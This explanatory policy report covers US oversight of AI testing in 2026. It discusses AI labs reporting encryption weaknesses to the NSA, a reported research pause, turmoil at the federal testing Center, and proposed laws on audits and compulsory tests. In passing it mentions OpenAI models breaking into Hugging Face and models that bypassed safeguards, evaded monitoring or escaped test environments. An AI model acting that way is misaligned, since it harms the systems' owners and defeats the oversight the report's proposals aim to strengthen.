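The encryption work shows what the government and the companies could each do without the other. In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing any one program would not remove them.

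Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. If AI finds a faster way to solve such a problem, an attacker may be able to read messages or forge signatures that depend on its difficulty. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

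| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and the administration begin private discussions |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI research on cryptography, according to one source |
| November | Google's research comes almost to a standstill |
| 2 December | The NSA publicly urges a faster move to new encryption |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement |
| 7 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering lasting restrictions |
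| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause |

The companies found the weaknesses, and nothing in the public record suggests that federal testers found them first. The NSA may have already known about some of them, since breaking codes is one of its main jobs and it would have kept such knowledge secret. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government promptly, and VandeHei reports that they informed both the NSA and the Center. But the government relied on their willingness to report. A less cooperative company could have kept the discovery to itself or published it.

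The NSA was better placed to decide what to do next. On 2 December it advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It also told them to build systems that can switch methods easily, which is sensible because AI might find a weakness in the new mathematics too. Officials said there was no immediate threat. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

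### The reported request to pause

The evidence that the NSA asked for a pause comes from unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei also reports a request from the administration but could not establish whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, but wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

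The NSA then said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). DiMolfetta wrote that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could deny slowing AI in general and still have asked for a halt in this one field. Several news organisations reported the request and the NSA did not specifically deny it, so it probably did ask.

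Publishing a new attack on encryption before banks and governments have changed their systems would help criminals and spies. Thieves could also steal a nearly finished attack from researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue". He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when".

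The argument against the pause is that other countries will keep working. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. One of Reuters' sources said the delay at Anthropic was nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. If the lead is closer to half a year, as most estimates for hacking suggest, the share is about a third. Neither estimate measures code-breaking, so the actual share could be larger or smaller.

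The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Reuters reports that the agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking. The rule would let it warn defenders early, but also use a weakness for spying before anyone fixed it. In this case the NSA warned the public, which counts in its favour, although outsiders cannot tell how long it waited or whether it held anything back.

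Another proposal would require AI industry workers to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The companies employ many foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions or keep them away from important research. Some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if the government classified it. The government would gain control over the research, but the companies would have fewer people able to do it, and defenders might take longer to learn of the next weakness.

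Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically controlled exports of cryptography. In the 1990s, the government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

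## Who should control federal testing: the disputes and bills of 2026

In December it was unclear which agency would enforce any limits on cryptography research, and control of AI testing in general was just as unsettled. During 2026 the Center had two directors and then an acting head, changed its name and came under closer White House control. Members of Congress proposed several ways to enlarge or reorganise it, but Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December.

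### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the Center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because the administration dislikes the company.

Chris Fall took over the same month. He had spent three years as a vice president at MITRE and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. An official said the appointment had been temporary from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

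NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the Center's acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the post was still vacant. Raman also runs NIST, whose main research account is about 120 times the Center's appropriation. The Center therefore had no full-time leader to negotiate with developers or argue for its budget during the months when AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

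In September President Trump began a campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and the Center became CAISSI. The Center's previous renaming, in June 2025, came with new instructions, but this one does not seem to have changed its duties or budget. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, so the name poorly describes what the Center tests. Officials use the new term. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

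### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, summarising a story in The Information, reported a plan to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the Center. If so, the White House had shared control since about April, when it removed Burns, and the October plan made an existing arrangement more formal.

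The Associated Press story that ABC News published in November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that staff at the Center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center, so it is unclear whether the three officials changed jobs or kept their jobs and gained new supervisors.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the Center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Supporters of the change think it could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support this argument, since the people who decided to take Anthropic's models offline had access to the president and the Center's director apparently did not. Kratsios has also backed a bigger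 budget, telling a House hearing in July that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Critics fear that officials will change the Center's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell without full public reports on American models. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who halted the Center's reports in June.

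Both sides could be right. The Center's staff might have more say in private decisions but less freedom to tell the public what they found. The change could also affect the tests, because developers share their models voluntarily. A company that saw the government force Anthropic's models offline might share less with testers who answer to the White House than with a measurement agency.

The intelligence agencies gained influence too. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. The new role gave Clayton a say in how all the testing bodies work together, but it did not create the evaluation centre that Cairncross had wanted under the director.

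### The AI Security and Innovation Act

No law sets out the Center's duties, so a commerce secretary can change them with an announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the Center legal status and rename it again, this time as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

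The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately each year. Even if the bill passed, the Center could still receive only $10 million.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the Center needed. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal, a House procedural rule that bars a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. That ceiling was $20 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

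A budget of $20 million would be only a third more than the Center can spend in 2026. With a staff of 30, that would be about $670,000 per employee, still less than at UK AISI. A budget of $100 million would be slightly larger than UK AISI's total budget.

The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the Center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit and withdrew that amendment as well. If the limit stays, a larger budget might pay for more computing time but not many more specialists who know how to use it.

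Establishing the Center in law would make it harder to abolish and might reassure potential recruits. Doing so would not necessarily have protected Burns, since the White House can remove the head of a statutory office unless Congress restricts that power.

### Audits instead of government tests

On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the Center and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The Center would also start licensing and supervising private organisations that audit AI models. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

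This would ease the shortage of government testers, because the auditors would do much of the testing. But the developers would presumably pay the auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients. The Center could counter this by withdrawing licences, but only if it had enough skilled staff to repeat some audits and catch the bad ones.

The draft drew opposition over a different provision, a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

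Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require independent audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. The requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models during testing. Such rules would address what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than an audit before release.

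Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI regulation on 7 October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and the government and outside groups would test these models continuously. Developers would have to report safety incidents. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, but the details would come later (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Of all these proposals, Cantwell's would go furthest towards making federal tests compulsory, but it is the least developed.

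### Where the bills stood in December

| Proposal | Effect on testing | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal status for the Center, $20 million a year, study of moving it | House committee approved it on 25 June |
| S. 3952 (Young and Cantwell) | Legal status for the Center, voluntary testing standards | Introduced in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million, licensed auditors | Discussion draft of 4 June |
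| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Cantwell's framework | Federal standards, continuous testing | Published on 7 October without bill text |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

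Democrats won the House in November, and Lofgren is likely to lead the Science Committee. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reports that her three legislative priorities are AI, quantum technology and fusion, and that she expects politics to make AI the hardest of the three. Lofgren also wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Such laws could matter as much to the Center as a higher funding ceiling, because Congress has so far given it "up to" $10 million with no guaranteed minimum.

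The annual spending bill for 2027 offers little sign of a large increase for the Center. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms but gives no amount for the Center. The bill totals about $81 billion, so Congress could find $20 million (about one dollar in 4,000) or even $100 million (about one in 800) if it wanted to.

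Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the annual defence bill because that bill nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A text dated 8 December includes easier hiring of scientists and engineers at DARPA in its part on research and testing (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The Center competes for some of the same people, but none of the section headings in that part mentions it.

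A separate Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill concerns commercial models that the military already uses, so it would add little to testing before release.

### Five designs compared

The next table shows which of the government's main shortages each design would relieve. The judgements assume that Congress would fund each design but grant no powers beyond those in the proposal.

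| Design | Staff | Computing | Access to models | Cleared facilities | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger Center | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| A separate agency in the Commerce Department | Perhaps | No | No | No | Only if Congress adds it |
| The Energy Department's laboratories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
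| The Cantwell-Rounds testing sites | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Enlarging the Center is the simplest choice because it already has agreements with five developers and experience testing their models. More money would let it run longer tests and keep more than one or two people in each speciality, but it would still pay far less than the companies do. Kratsios suggested hiring talented people for "tours of duty", which would make the lower salary easier to accept but require the Center to keep training replacements.

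The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the Center out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into a separate agency within the department. A separate agency could make its own case for funding and might find it easier to recruit a well-known director. But it would still answer to a secretary whose department exists to promote American business, and its small staff would have to spend time setting up their own contracts, buildings and personnel systems.

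Some lawmakers have discussed moving the Center to the Energy, Defense or State Department to avoid the conflict with Commerce's commercial mission, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. Energy has the strongest case for hosting tests because its laboratories have supercomputers and secure buildings. However, it also works with AI companies on scientific research, so the move would create a new conflict of interest. State's diplomatic expertise could help with foreign partners but not with the tests.

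### Research centres as a check on the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu names four federally funded research centres that could check the NSA's classified findings: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, and a national security centre at MITRE. All four have worked on AI and computer security for the agencies involved.

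Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over private auditors. Liu compares the arrangement with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials make the final decision.

The centres are less independent of the NSA because its parent, the Defense Department, already pays for much of their work and would choose the assessors under the proposal. A centre that contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. Congress could reduce this problem by letting another body, such as NIST, choose the assessors, or by giving its own committees copies of the assessors' classified reports.

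Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then find out whether it qualified, and why a competitor had access before it did. Publishing the criteria would need no additional testers and reveal nothing about the benchmark.

### The Cantwell-Rounds letter

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October. They asked for standards, independent testing, audits and more use of AI in defence. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The senators included cases in which models bypassed safeguards or evaded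 monitoring, as well as break-ins.

The senators proposed that the Center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories become federal testing sites. According to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026), these sites would test models for hacking ability and other dangers, and check whether they escape test environments or break rules on their own. Universities, independent research groups and qualified companies could also run tests.

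The proposal has two advantages over enlarging the Center. Several sites could work on different models at the same time, and they could catch mistakes by repeating some of each other's tests. The senators also want standards for the places where companies train, test and use models internally, which pre-release tests do not cover.

Cantwell's aide told Roll Call that government experts would test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, which requires secret knowledge, and that outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. This is a sensible division of the work, but hacking does not fit either category well because a full assessment needs both the NSA's secret knowledge and private testers' skills.

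Adding more testers does not guarantee that developers will give them access. METR examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, and CyberScoop reports that non-disclosure agreements limited what METR's researchers could discuss, although they could publicise some findings about catastrophic risks. A university at a federal testing site would face the same limits unless the government obtained the model first and set the terms. The senators can urge the administration to do this, but the administration would probably need a new law to compel an unwilling company.

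### Whether compulsory testing would favour large companies

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support, ABC News reported. Anthropic's chief executive had gone further in June, proposing that the government be able to block dangerous models. Both companies benefit when government testers find flaws that their own staff missed. They might also prefer one national standard to different rules in every state. The Great American AI Act would have offered large developers such a standard in return for audits.

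Their support is open to the accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. A large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new competitor can, so it may benefit from a testing requirement even though it must pay for the tests. If a thorough hacking test costs $285,000 in computing time, as in the rough calculation for the Center's own tests, that is about 0.3% of the value of the free use that Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing, but nearly 3% of everything a start-up with $10 million has. Twice-yearly audits would double the cost.

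The usual reply to the objection about cost is to exempt small developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on only a "handful of companies". This answers most of the objection, but a developer's size, like the amount of computing it uses, is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its model is. A rule based on a short, inexpensive screening test, with the full test only for models that did well on it, would catch more of the dangerous models from small developers.

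The choice of tester also affects who pays. When the Center tests a model, taxpayers cover most of the cost, so a start-up loses little except time. If licensed auditors did the testing, the developer would probably pay the full cost. Critics who worry about small companies therefore have a reason to prefer a well-funded public tester, even though many of them also want a smaller government.

Regulatory capture can happen even when testing is voluntary. Under the present system, the largest developers commented on a draft of the White House's framework that smaller ones could not read, and each developer decides how much to show the testers. A law with published criteria would reduce the largest developers' advantage, as long as the companies did not write the criteria.

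None of the proposals would do much about open-weight models from China. Cantwell's standards would cover open-source models, but American officials cannot make Z.ai or Moonshot wait for a test before publishing their weights. If compulsory tests delayed only American open models, some users would probably switch to Chinese ones, which the Center can usually examine only after release.
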